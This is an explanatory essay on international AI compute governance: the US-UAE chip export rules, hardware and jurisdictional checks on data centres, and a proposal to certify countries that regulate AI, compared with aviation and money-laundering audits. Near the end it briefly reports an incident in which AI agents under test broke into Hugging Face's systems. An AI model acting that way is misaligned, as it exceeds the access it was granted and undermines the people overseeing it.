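In October 2023 the United States extended its license requirement for exporting advanced AI chips to China to more countries, including the UAE, partly to keep chips from reaching China through other buyers. Exporters had to tell the Commerce Department who would receive the chips and why. The department could refuse a license or attach conditions that still applied after delivery.

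G42 had close ties to Chinese companies and tried to reassure Washington by promising to remove equipment made by the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and by selling its Chinese investments. But Axios' *Scoop* (2024), citing Bloomberg, reports that a fund overseen by Tahnoon, who also oversaw G42, took over those investments.

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, according to Fortune's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). The two companies also signed an assurance agreement, in which they promised the American and Emirati governments that the technology would be used securely and responsibly. Microsoft could fine G42 for violations, enforce the fines through arbitration in London without going to an Emirati court, and seize G42's assets in many countries, according to Free Malaysia Today's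 *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024).

This was a clever way around the problem of suing a company that belongs to the host country's ruling family, but it also made Microsoft responsible for enforcing the agreement against a customer in which it had invested. The American government's role was vague. Smith called the provisions for its approval "informal" and said one could tell whether the commerce secretary approved of something, while her department insisted that the normal licensing rules applied. The companies have not published the agreement, so people in the UAE cannot find out what it says about surveillance or enforce it.

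Concern about China held up the chips for months, and the department cleared the first of them for Microsoft's project in December 2024.

### The 2025 partnership and the first large licences

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration extended the licence requirement for the most advanced chips to the whole world, with terms that varied by group of countries. In May, two days before the presidents unveiled the campus, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind this rule. According to the law firm Covington, it stopped enforcing the rule but never formally repealed it.

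In the partnership announced that month, the UAE promised to prevent the diversion of American technology, and both governments promised to strengthen "know your customer" checks, which require a cloud company to establish who is renting its computers. Only large American cloud companies and approved providers would have access to the computing power. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that American companies would operate the data centres. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres, according to The Straits Times. The announcement did not specify who would check compliance or what would happen if somebody broke a promise.

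G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, but they arrived slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the export of 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors to G42 and the Saudi company Humain, enough to fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Just Security writes that the department reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to deliver the investments it had pledged, and that only a first batch had reached G42 by July 2026. The department thus used the licences both to regulate the chips and to negotiate over trade.

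### The rule of July 2026

American export law sorts countries into groups, which determine what goods exporters may send there without an individual licence. The UAE had been in two groups for countries of concern, one for missiles and one for chemical and biological weapons. On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department removed it from both and put it in Country Group A:5, alongside close American allies in Europe and Asia. No other Middle Eastern country is in that group, not even Israel (Semafor, *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*, 2026).

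Membership of the group does not by itself entitle anyone in the UAE to AI chips. The department kept the licence requirement for the country but exempted certain buyers, relying partly on the Biden rule that it had stopped enforcing elsewhere. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lists these buyers. An exporter can skip the licence only if the company receiving the chips and every end user are on the list.

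| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Other sensitive goods without a licence | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless the department acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Yes | Yes | Includes their subsidiaries |
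| MGX, a state-backed investment company | No | No | Department intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies | No | No | May apply, with a decision due in 30 days |

The third column refers to a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which lets exporters send certain military, space and industrial goods if they meet paperwork and record-keeping conditions. The exception can also cover goods that the United States controls to prevent misuse by police, though general restrictions may still exclude some of them. The old US ban on selling such goods to China was based on these controls.

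G42 and Core42 can keep their approval beyond April 2027 if they become American companies, or they can apply again. The department did not say what becoming American means, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). In September G42 was in early talks about selling a majority stake to an American company or setting up a new entity in the United States but had made no final decision, according to Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026).

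Under the rule, most Emirati companies still need a licence, but the exempt buyers include nearly everyone likely to build a large AI data centre in the UAE. Lawyers and critics describe the rule very differently, and both descriptions are fair. Morgan Lewis, which advises exporters, stresses that the rule "does not generally ease" chip exports to the UAE, while Just Security writes that the government and G42 now have "near-unfettered access".

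The department issued the rule without first inviting public comments, as export control law allows. The commerce secretary decides on new applicants and must consult the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. Americans can at least press their representatives to question these officials, but residents of the UAE have no similar route in either country.

### What the United States can still check

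Approved buyers remain subject to American rules about the end user and the end use. An exporter needs a licence to supply a company headquartered in China, even at its office in Dubai. According to Covington, an exporter may also need a licence if it knows, or has reason to know, that a Chinese company will use the chips to train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Exporters must keep records for five years, and those using the Strategic Trade Authorization must also report shipments electronically. The department has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities.

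The rule removed a more useful control, the conditions in individual licences. Just Security argues that these conditions had limited China's remote use of data centres in the UAE, and that those limits no longer apply. Covington's account shows that some restrictions survive, but they apply only to forbidden purposes. A Chinese company that rents computers in Abu Dhabi to train an ordinary commercial model might not trigger them, and it is hard to know how an army might later use the model. The partnership's customer checks should help if somebody enforces them. Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, called some of the commentary on the rule "inaccurate", and his company says that the change will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

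Technical checks could replace some of the lost paperwork. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 of them and assesses how close each is to working. One of the more practical checks measures how far a chip could be from a trusted server. The server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Abu Dhabi within five milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. An answer from Beijing, about 6,000 kilometres away, would take at least 40 milliseconds.

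Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers could cover the world for less than $1 million over several years. The method would detect chips smuggled from Abu Dhabi to China, but it would not detect a customer in Shenzhen renting a chip that stays in Abu Dhabi, or Emirati police using one to search camera footage.

How people use chips is harder to check. Software can tell AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy from power use and network traffic, but that result came from cooperative users, and nobody has systematically tested the software on people trying to hide what they are doing. Some Nvidia chips can produce a signed record of the program they run, though not yet across the hundreds or thousands of chips that train a leading model. Meters inside chips that count their calculations would take up to four years to develop and about four more to spread widely. Inspectors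 could visit data centres now without any new technology. Ansari's main objection is that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. The published American rule does not give inspectors a general right to enter Emirati data centres.

### How an operator brings its own country's law

The United States can also regulate an American company that runs a data centre in Abu Dhabi, because international law lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. American law can then apply alongside Emirati law. Washington could order the operator to keep records of its customers, report large training runs or close an account.

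Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how common this is. They collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries other than the United States, and recorded who operated each one. American companies ran 18 percent of the projects, but these made up 48 percent of the total investment, which the researchers used as a rough measure of computing power. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the American share of investment was 56 percent. Across all projects, Chinese companies accounted for 5 percent of investment and companies from the host country for 11 percent.

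By another estimate, 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is inside the United States. Richardson and colleagues add 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent and conclude that American law could reach about 76 percent of the world's capacity. The figure is rough. They could not identify the operator for 36 percent of the investment, and they counted all of it as beyond American reach. If the unknown operators resembled the known ones, the total would be almost 90 percent. But China discloses little about its data centres, so the sample probably overstates the American share.

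The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the announcement of Stargate UAE, but the project fits the pattern well. Oracle and OpenAI will run a data centre in a building that G42 paid for. If the United States ordered an account closed, the companies could close it remotely, as Microsoft did when it cut off Unit 8200.

Richardson and colleagues caution that a legal claim over a data centre does not guarantee control. Emirati police have access to the site and could arrest the operator's local staff. If G42 owns the chips, it could also try to replace an operator that obeyed an unwelcome American order, though it would then risk losing its supply of new chips. American leverage is weaker still where G42 or Core42 runs its own data centres. The condition about becoming American companies therefore has some practical importance, because a G42 under American law would have to answer to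 American courts and regulators. The condition would achieve little if G42 merely registered an office in Delaware and left Tahnoon in charge.

An American operator does not necessarily protect residents' privacy. American law can require a cloud company to hand over data it stores abroad, so the American and Emirati governments may both get access to a Dubai resident's data, and the resident may be unable to vote for either government.

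### Whom the terms protect

Nearly all the published terms protect American interests. Limits on resale and Chinese end users are meant to keep chips from a rival. Security requirements protect the chips and model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and could be copied by a thief. The partnership reserves capacity for American cloud companies and brings Emirati money to American data centres. The UAE gets technology it cannot make and stronger ties to the United States, which helps defend it.

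No published term forbids the Emirati government from using the chips to watch residents. The rule exempts government agencies, including the armed forces, and does not exclude the police or intelligence services from that exemption. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said that Stargate UAE would be able to connect every government agency in the country to the most advanced AI models. Most of that use may be harmless, such as answering questions about visas, but a political police force would also want a model that can read millions of messages and summarise what each person thinks of the government. OpenAI and Oracle could refuse such work under their own terms of service, but a resident who suspected it was happening would have to persuade a foreign company to investigate the government of the country hosting it.

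American officials could have excluded security agencies from the exemption, or required buyers to accept audits and a ban on mass surveillance. They could still raise such terms when G42's status comes up for review in April 2027, though nothing suggests that they plan to. The UAE might refuse the terms, or accept them and break them in secret. Even so, a written ban would give the operators' employees a violation to report and the department grounds to remove a buyer from the list.

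People outside the Emirates get only slightly more protection from dangerous models. The rules on weapons of mass destruction apply to exporters who know of a plan involving such weapons, but neither the rule nor the partnership announcement requires anyone to test a model before releasing it. In 2023 President Biden ordered rules that would have made American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act covers developers who offer their models in Europe, wherever they train them, and sets extra duties for the largest models. It would not stop an Emirati institute from training a risky model and using it within the Emirates.

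American AI companies that move work to Abu Dhabi remain subject to American law, so they cannot escape their home country's rules as easily as OTRAG did in Zaire. The US government also helped arrange the move and has chosen to ask for very little on safety.

### The dispute over the deal

Supporters have a reasonable strategic case. The Commerce Department cites the UAE's support in the war against Iran, its status as the largest American trading partner in the Middle East, and its controls on trade in sensitive goods. The rule will create revenue for American companies (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The UAE has also joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for AI (Mujtaba, *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*). If Washington had kept refusing chips, Abu Dhabi might have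 turned to Huawei, leaving the United States with no operators there and no say over the customers.

That last argument justifies selling the chips, but it does not explain why the department dropped the conditions. The licences of November 2025 showed that the UAE would accept security and reporting requirements in return for chips. The process was painfully slow, but the department could have sped it up and kept the requirements. Just Security calls control over compute potentially one of the most valuable geopolitical assets the United States has, and finds little that the country got in return. The UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. The department mentions more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, but Semafor describes this as a pledge.

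Critics also point to financial ties between the people involved. Before the November licences, Tahnoon bought a stake worth half a billion dollars in a cryptocurrency company that the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff, had founded. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX then used that company's digital currency to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The July rule includes a sentence promising MGX favourable treatment, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, called for Lutnick to testify about it. The White House has denied any conflict of interest, saying that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust.

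The war and the trade relationship could explain the rule by themselves, so this evidence doesn't prove that the payments bought it. But officials who regulate a foreign company should not work for a president whose family does business with its owner. The arrangement makes it impossible to tell whether they relaxed the conditions because the UAE had earned their trust, and it would raise the same doubt about any renewal of G42's approval.

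The United States still has some leverage. Chips become outdated within a few years, the department can take a buyer off the list, and G42's talks about American ownership suggest that the April 2027 deadline is having some effect. That leverage will probably shrink as the campus grows. Chips already delivered will keep working whatever Washington decides, and American companies with billions of dollars invested in Abu Dhabi will have good reason to lobby against any cutoff.

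## A proposal to certify countries that regulate AI

In the chip deal with the UAE, a single supplier state set the terms and asked for little on safety. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that many countries set such terms together. An International AI Organization would write minimum safety standards for the most capable AI models, audit whether each country enforces them, and certify the countries that do. Members would refuse to trade in AI with uncertified countries. Nobody has set up such an organization.

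The organisation would audit governments and leave national regulators to inspect companies. The OPCW, by contrast, inspected Syria's weapons sites itself. Trager and colleagues chose this design partly to protect commercial and military secrets. An international inspector inside a leading AI company could pass the company's methods to a rival state. The scheme would cover only civilian AI, not systems built under a government's direct authority for its army or intelligence services.

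### Licences and trade bans

Under one version of the standards, each country would license models, developers and data centres. A developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would have to describe the data, training method and hardware to the regulator in advance. The developer would also need a company licence, which would depend on good security and a record of following the rules. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence too. They could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers and would have to report customers who train the largest models.

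These thresholds were only examples. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, a thousand chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days. A data centre with 900 chips would need no licence and could do the same work in 32 days. The developer would still need permission for the model, but the data centre's operator would not have to report the training run. Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators watch for developers who split their work between small sites, and that they adjust the limits as algorithms improve.

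Members could ban exporting chips and models to uncertified countries and importing products that rely on AI from them. In a stricter version, a country would have to write both bans into its own law to get a certificate. Governments usually prefer to let others punish a violator, but under the stricter version the punishment would be automatic, and a government that wanted to spare a friend would have to change its law and risk its own certificate. Trager and colleagues admit that the arrangement might unravel if a few large markets left. They think World Trade Organization rules allow the bans, since those rules let countries restrict trade to protect health, safety or essential security interests. It is less settled whether those exceptions cover restrictions based on how a product was made.

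### One country's path through the scheme

Suppose the army took power four years ago in Nerova, an invented country. A foreign company runs a data centre there with 6,000 advanced chips, and a local firm rents the chips to train language models that it sells abroad. The government has copied the international standards into law and applies for a certificate.

The auditors find nothing wrong with Nerova's law, but they learn from the regulator's files that it has four engineers, has never refused a licence, and approved the local firm's largest model after training had finished. A general's brother owns part of the firm. Nerova fails the audit because Trager and colleagues want auditors to judge whether a country can reliably enforce its rules, though they do not describe an audit in this much detail.

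The organisation offers to monitor the firms itself, so Nerova's government would only have to punish violations. This would suit a government that merely lacks engineers, but the generals refuse because their secret police use the same data centre. The generals could also put the whole site under army command and call its work military, which would take it outside the scheme.

Supplier states now stop selling chips to Nerova. Chips already installed keep working, but the data centre can't legally replace or add to them. If members also withhold advanced models, a hospital may lose the foreign software that reads its X-rays. The local firm loses its customers abroad, including a German carmaker that used its model to translate manuals. It is unclear how a customs officer would detect continued use of the model, since a translated manual doesn't show where the model was trained. Trager and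 colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods.

A neighbouring country could resell chips to Nerova at a high price, but it would lose its own certificate if other members found out. The generals must then choose between letting the regulator do its work and living without the trade. Their choice will probably depend on how much they earn from the AI industry and how much they fear outside scrutiny.

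### Aviation audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited its members' safety regulators since 1999. Auditors compare a country's law with international standards, interview officials and check whether the regulator examined airlines before licensing them. ICAO publishes each country's level of compliance and can declare a "significant safety concern" if the regulator cannot properly oversee its airlines.

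ICAO cannot ground an airline, but governments act on its findings or make their own assessments. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts a country in Category 2 if its regulator does not meet ICAO's standards. Airlines from that country can generally keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer inspection, but cannot add any, and those that do not already fly there cannot start.

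Thailand's experience suggests this can work on an unelected government. The army took power in May 2014. The following January, ICAO found that the aviation department had licensed airlines without checking them properly. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, ICAO published a significant safety concern in June 2015, and the FAA moved Thailand to Category 2 in December. The junta replaced the department with a new authority, which hired British experts and re-examined the airlines. ICAO lifted its warning in October 2017, although the FAA did not restore Thailand's rating until 2025. Foreign regulators did not have to decide whether the generals had a right to rule. Thailand depended heavily on tourists who arrived by air, so the generals had a strong reason to comply.

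Countries that lack skilled staff can also get help. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, ICAO brought in experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States to train its officials.

Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew several thousandfold. Better aircraft and navigation explain much of this improvement, so the figures do not measure the effect of the audits. Aviation is also easier to control than AI. A large aircraft has to land at an airport, where officials can inspect it or turn it away, while a model can cross a border as a file.

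### Money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes. Reviewers check each country's laws against 40 recommendations and use 11 outcomes to judge whether the laws work. A country with serious weaknesses that has promised to fix them goes on the grey list and reports on its progress. In *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2026), FATF asks all governments to require extra checks on transactions with countries on the black list. In the most serious cases, it also asks them to take countermeasures, which can include limits on financial dealings with the country.

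In October 2026 FATF removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, Monaco and the Democratic Republic of Congo from its grey list. Congo had been on it for four years. That left 18 countries, according to 品傳媒's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026). Vietnam stayed on the list, and FATF warned it of further steps because the deadlines for ten promised reforms had passed in May 2025.

There is fairly good evidence that listing countries changes their laws. The political scientist Julia Morse, in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), found that listed countries were more likely to adopt laws against terrorist financing that met FATF's standard. Much of the pressure came from banks and investors, who treated a listing as a sign of risk. Trager and colleagues cite FATF's own figures that 76 percent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. But FATF also said that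 many countries still struggled to put their laws into effect, and nobody can reliably measure how much money criminals launder. Jason Sharman, in *The Money Laundry* (2011), argued that poor countries had copied the standard rules under pressure and got few benefits from them. If an AI regulator audited only laws, countries would probably pass many new ones too, but they might not enforce them.

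The effect on capital flows is less certain. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), studied 89 developing and emerging economies between 2000 and 2017 and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. They tried to adjust for the fact that countries are often already in trouble when they are listed, but no such adjustment is perfect. Robert Kudrle's 2009 study of tax havens found no consistent effect from blacklisting. The UAE attracted record foreign investment in 2023 while it was on the grey list.

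### Governments that stay on the black list

Only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar are on FATF's black list. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that FATF asks for countermeasures against North Korea and Iran but only extra checks on Myanmar. North Korea's rulers have put up with isolation for decades, and they get foreign currency in other ways. According to 品傳媒, the FBI recently blamed North Korea for the theft of more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

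FATF blacklisted Myanmar in October 2022, after the country missed a deadline for reforms. In a May 2026 notice, Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2026) repeated FATF's warning that it would consider countermeasures if Myanmar made no further progress by June. In June FATF found some progress, but said Myanmar urgently needed to investigate and prosecute money laundering. By October FATF had moved the deadline for progress to February 2027. Meanwhile, Japan was lobbying to take Myanmar off the list, according to AsiaOne's *Japan pushes to remove Myanmar from global financial watchdog's blacklist* (2026). Japanese companies had stayed in Myanmar after the coup, and a Japanese official said that delisting would make business easier and help the economy recover. FATF kept Myanmar on the list that month.

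The generals have not suffered enough to change course, and the militias that protect the fraud compounds profit from the crimes that FATF wants them to stop. An AI certificate would have the same weakness. A government that wanted an AI industry could have reason to comply, as Thailand's generals did because they needed air travel. A government that wanted only a single secret project, and already had the chips, would not be persuaded, though the lack of a certificate could still make the project slower and more expensive.

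FATF's lists also hurt ordinary people. FATF told governments not to disrupt aid, charities or the money that migrants send home to Myanmar. But a bank earns little from a small transfer to Myanmar and could face a large fine for a mistake, so it may refuse. A 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, an American association, found that two-thirds of US charities working abroad had trouble with their banks. Counter-terrorism rules in general caused this trouble, so the figure does not measure the effect of the lists.

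In 2024 FATF made the poorest countries less likely to be grey-listed, partly because they pose little risk to the financial system. An AI organisation could similarly, from the start, exempt uses such as medicine and education from its bans. It would also have to protect the companies that supply those services from punishment for honest mistakes, or they would withdraw as banks do.

### Models that anyone can download

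Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anybody copy the models, including people in an uncertified country. Trager and colleagues note that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Nerova could therefore use a model it could never have built, and cutting off its chips would be too late to prevent this.

Licensing could stop the publication of a dangerous model, because the regulator would control access to it. But this works only if every country able to build such a model takes part, since a single holdout could supply everyone else. Trager and colleagues think the five permanent members of the Security Council share an interest in preventing smaller groups from using open models to threaten them. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that American officials are considering restrictions on open models, which some people think are almost as bad as the danger.

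People under repressive governments have a particular reason to share that worry. A dissident can run a downloaded model at home without sending questions to a company that might pass them on to the police. This is a reason to restrict only the open models that fail specific safety tests, though it doesn't justify publishing a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon.

### Hosts that nobody wants to exclude

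Washington would probably be reluctant to cut off an ally that buys American chips, but a specialist agency that applies published criteria can penalise rich and friendly countries, at least when the penalty is moderate. The FAA kept Israel in Category 2 for about four years from 2008, and Mexico for more than two years from 2021. FATF listed the UAE from 2022 to 2024 and Monaco from 2024 to 2026.

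The most powerful countries are harder to exclude. In 2016 FATF reviewers gave the United States the lowest possible rating for transparency about who owns companies, but FATF has never listed it. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not blacklist Russia, although Ukraine asked it to. Excluding either country from AI trade would be harder still, because companies in a few countries build the leading models and design the chips. If an AI organisation refused to certify the United States, the other members would have to give up most of the technology they had joined to obtain.

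Nearly every country would also fail a strict audit. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 countries and the European Union, none of them home to a developer of the most advanced models. Only 22 percent of the provisions identified were legally binding. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample had a binding duty for developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the bodies that test models could act on the results. The organisation would probably have to begin with weak standards, which would let it certify important countries but give little assurance about them. It could then raise the standards on a published timetable, with help for countries that lacked staff. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the sample's most demanding rules for AI providers, so poor countries would not necessarily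 be the last to qualify.

### A safety certificate for a repressive government

Trager and colleagues focus on threats to public safety because governments disagree about privacy and other values. A state could therefore earn a certificate by testing dangerous models carefully, even if its police used safe ones to track critics. The UAE, for example, could easily afford an excellent licensing agency.

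The standards might even help such a government. Data centres would have to report customers who use advanced models for high-risk purposes, and a police state could treat political organising as one of them. Something similar has happened under FATF's rules. After a critical FATF review, Turkey passed a law in December 2020 that let its interior ministry suspend the board members of charities under terrorism investigation. Human rights groups said the government was using FATF as a pretext to control its critics. FATF later revised its standard to discourage excessive restrictions on charities.

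The organisation could make respect for human rights a condition of certification, but China would then almost certainly refuse to join, and the safety rules would not cover some of the most capable models. A narrower requirement that governments use customers' records only to enforce the safety standards might be achievable. Supplier states could also keep their own restrictions. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips, so the United States could still refuse to supply a certified government's police, although the UAE deal showed that it may not want to.

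### Who may write the rules

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane consider when a global institution has a right to rule. They reject state consent as the basis for that right because many governments do not represent their people, and weak states often have no real choice about joining. They also think a worldwide democracy is out of reach for now, so they propose more modest standards.

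Democratic states must continue to consent to the institution. It must not take part in serious injustice, particularly violations of basic human rights, and it must provide benefits that people could not get without it. Its claim to legitimacy weakens if a clearly better alternative is feasible. Its conduct must also roughly match its stated rules and goals. It must publish enough information for outsiders to judge whether it meets these conditions, and let them challenge what it does and whom it answers to.

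By these standards, an AI organisation would not need the consent of Nerova's generals, because they represent only themselves. But the people of Nerova have not consented either, and they could lose jobs and medical software because of the organisation's decisions. The proposal does best on benefits, since no single government can protect its people from a dangerous model built abroad. It would do badly on integrity if the organisation certified powerful countries that broke its rules.

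Trager and colleagues suggest that the certifying body could be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private groups. They suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, while keeping places for other countries, technical experts and civil society. Powerful countries might not join without reserved seats. But these seats would give a large role to the governments and industries that the rules are supposed to restrain, including China's government, which its citizens cannot vote out.

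Other countries already have little say. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 UN estimate that a hundred countries had joined none of the seven main international AI initiatives. Schwab and colleagues note that no African state helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI treaty, although countries outside Europe can join it.

Private groups could represent some people whose governments don't. Trager and colleagues describe the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood. Its highest body has environmental, social and economic chambers with equal votes, and its members include companies, campaign groups and indigenous organisations. An AI organisation could give exiles and human rights groups seats in a similar chamber. But nobody in Nerova would have elected them, and exiles sometimes favour sanctions that people at home would have to live with.

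A complaints office might do more. Since 1993, people who believe a project financed by the World Bank has harmed them have been able to complain to the bank's Inspection Panel without their government's permission. The panel examines whether the bank followed its own policies, but cannot punish the government. A similar office could hear from a Nerovan hospital that had lost its software, or from a dissident whose data the police had taken from a licensed data centre. It would have to protect their identities, and could at least tell the auditors what officials had left out.

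### The UN's panel and newer proposals

The UN has chosen a much weaker approach. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 independent experts and a yearly dialogue on governing AI. Neither can write binding rules, audit a country or restrict trade. Chesterman, who worked on an earlier UN advisory report, writes that governments discussing AI at a UN summit in 2024 were unwilling to create an ambitious institution and lacked the money for one.

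The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The report covered seven areas, including the economy, security and human rights, and warned that governments that wait for conclusive evidence may act too late, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The first dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups took part, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), so people without a representative government had some chance of being heard. But nobody at the dialogue could grant or refuse a certificate.

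In September the UN Scientific Panel on AI examined an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) says that stopping this incident does not ensure that people can control more capable agents. It also says that a local failure could spread across borders, which supports the case for common standards. Panel member Qinghua Lu suggested building on aviation's incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but warned that these may not be enough for AI. If they aren't, certifying countries with much confidence would require better tests.

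The panel could supply evidence for an AI organisation's standards if governments trust it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, argues that such bodies need to be free from political influence and to understand what governments can accept. They lose authority when they fail to balance the two.

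Newer proposals answer some of the objections to certification. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the largest models and could pause their development. Auditing models would depend less on a weak host country's regulator than auditing countries does, and would make it harder to certify a good law that nobody enforces. The treaty would still need the consent of the governments that host the developers, and it addresses dangerous models rather than repression.

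Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many gaps in their own laws before they agree internationally on which AI capabilities to prohibit. Trager and colleagues suggest that a group of willing countries could also begin certifying one another. A small group could agree faster and share secrets more easily, but the countries it left out would have less reason to accept its rules. Chesterman doubts that better designs will be enough, because the governments and companies that hold power over AI have different interests and may not want to use it for a common purpose. He argues that major changes in international institutions have usually needed a crisis.
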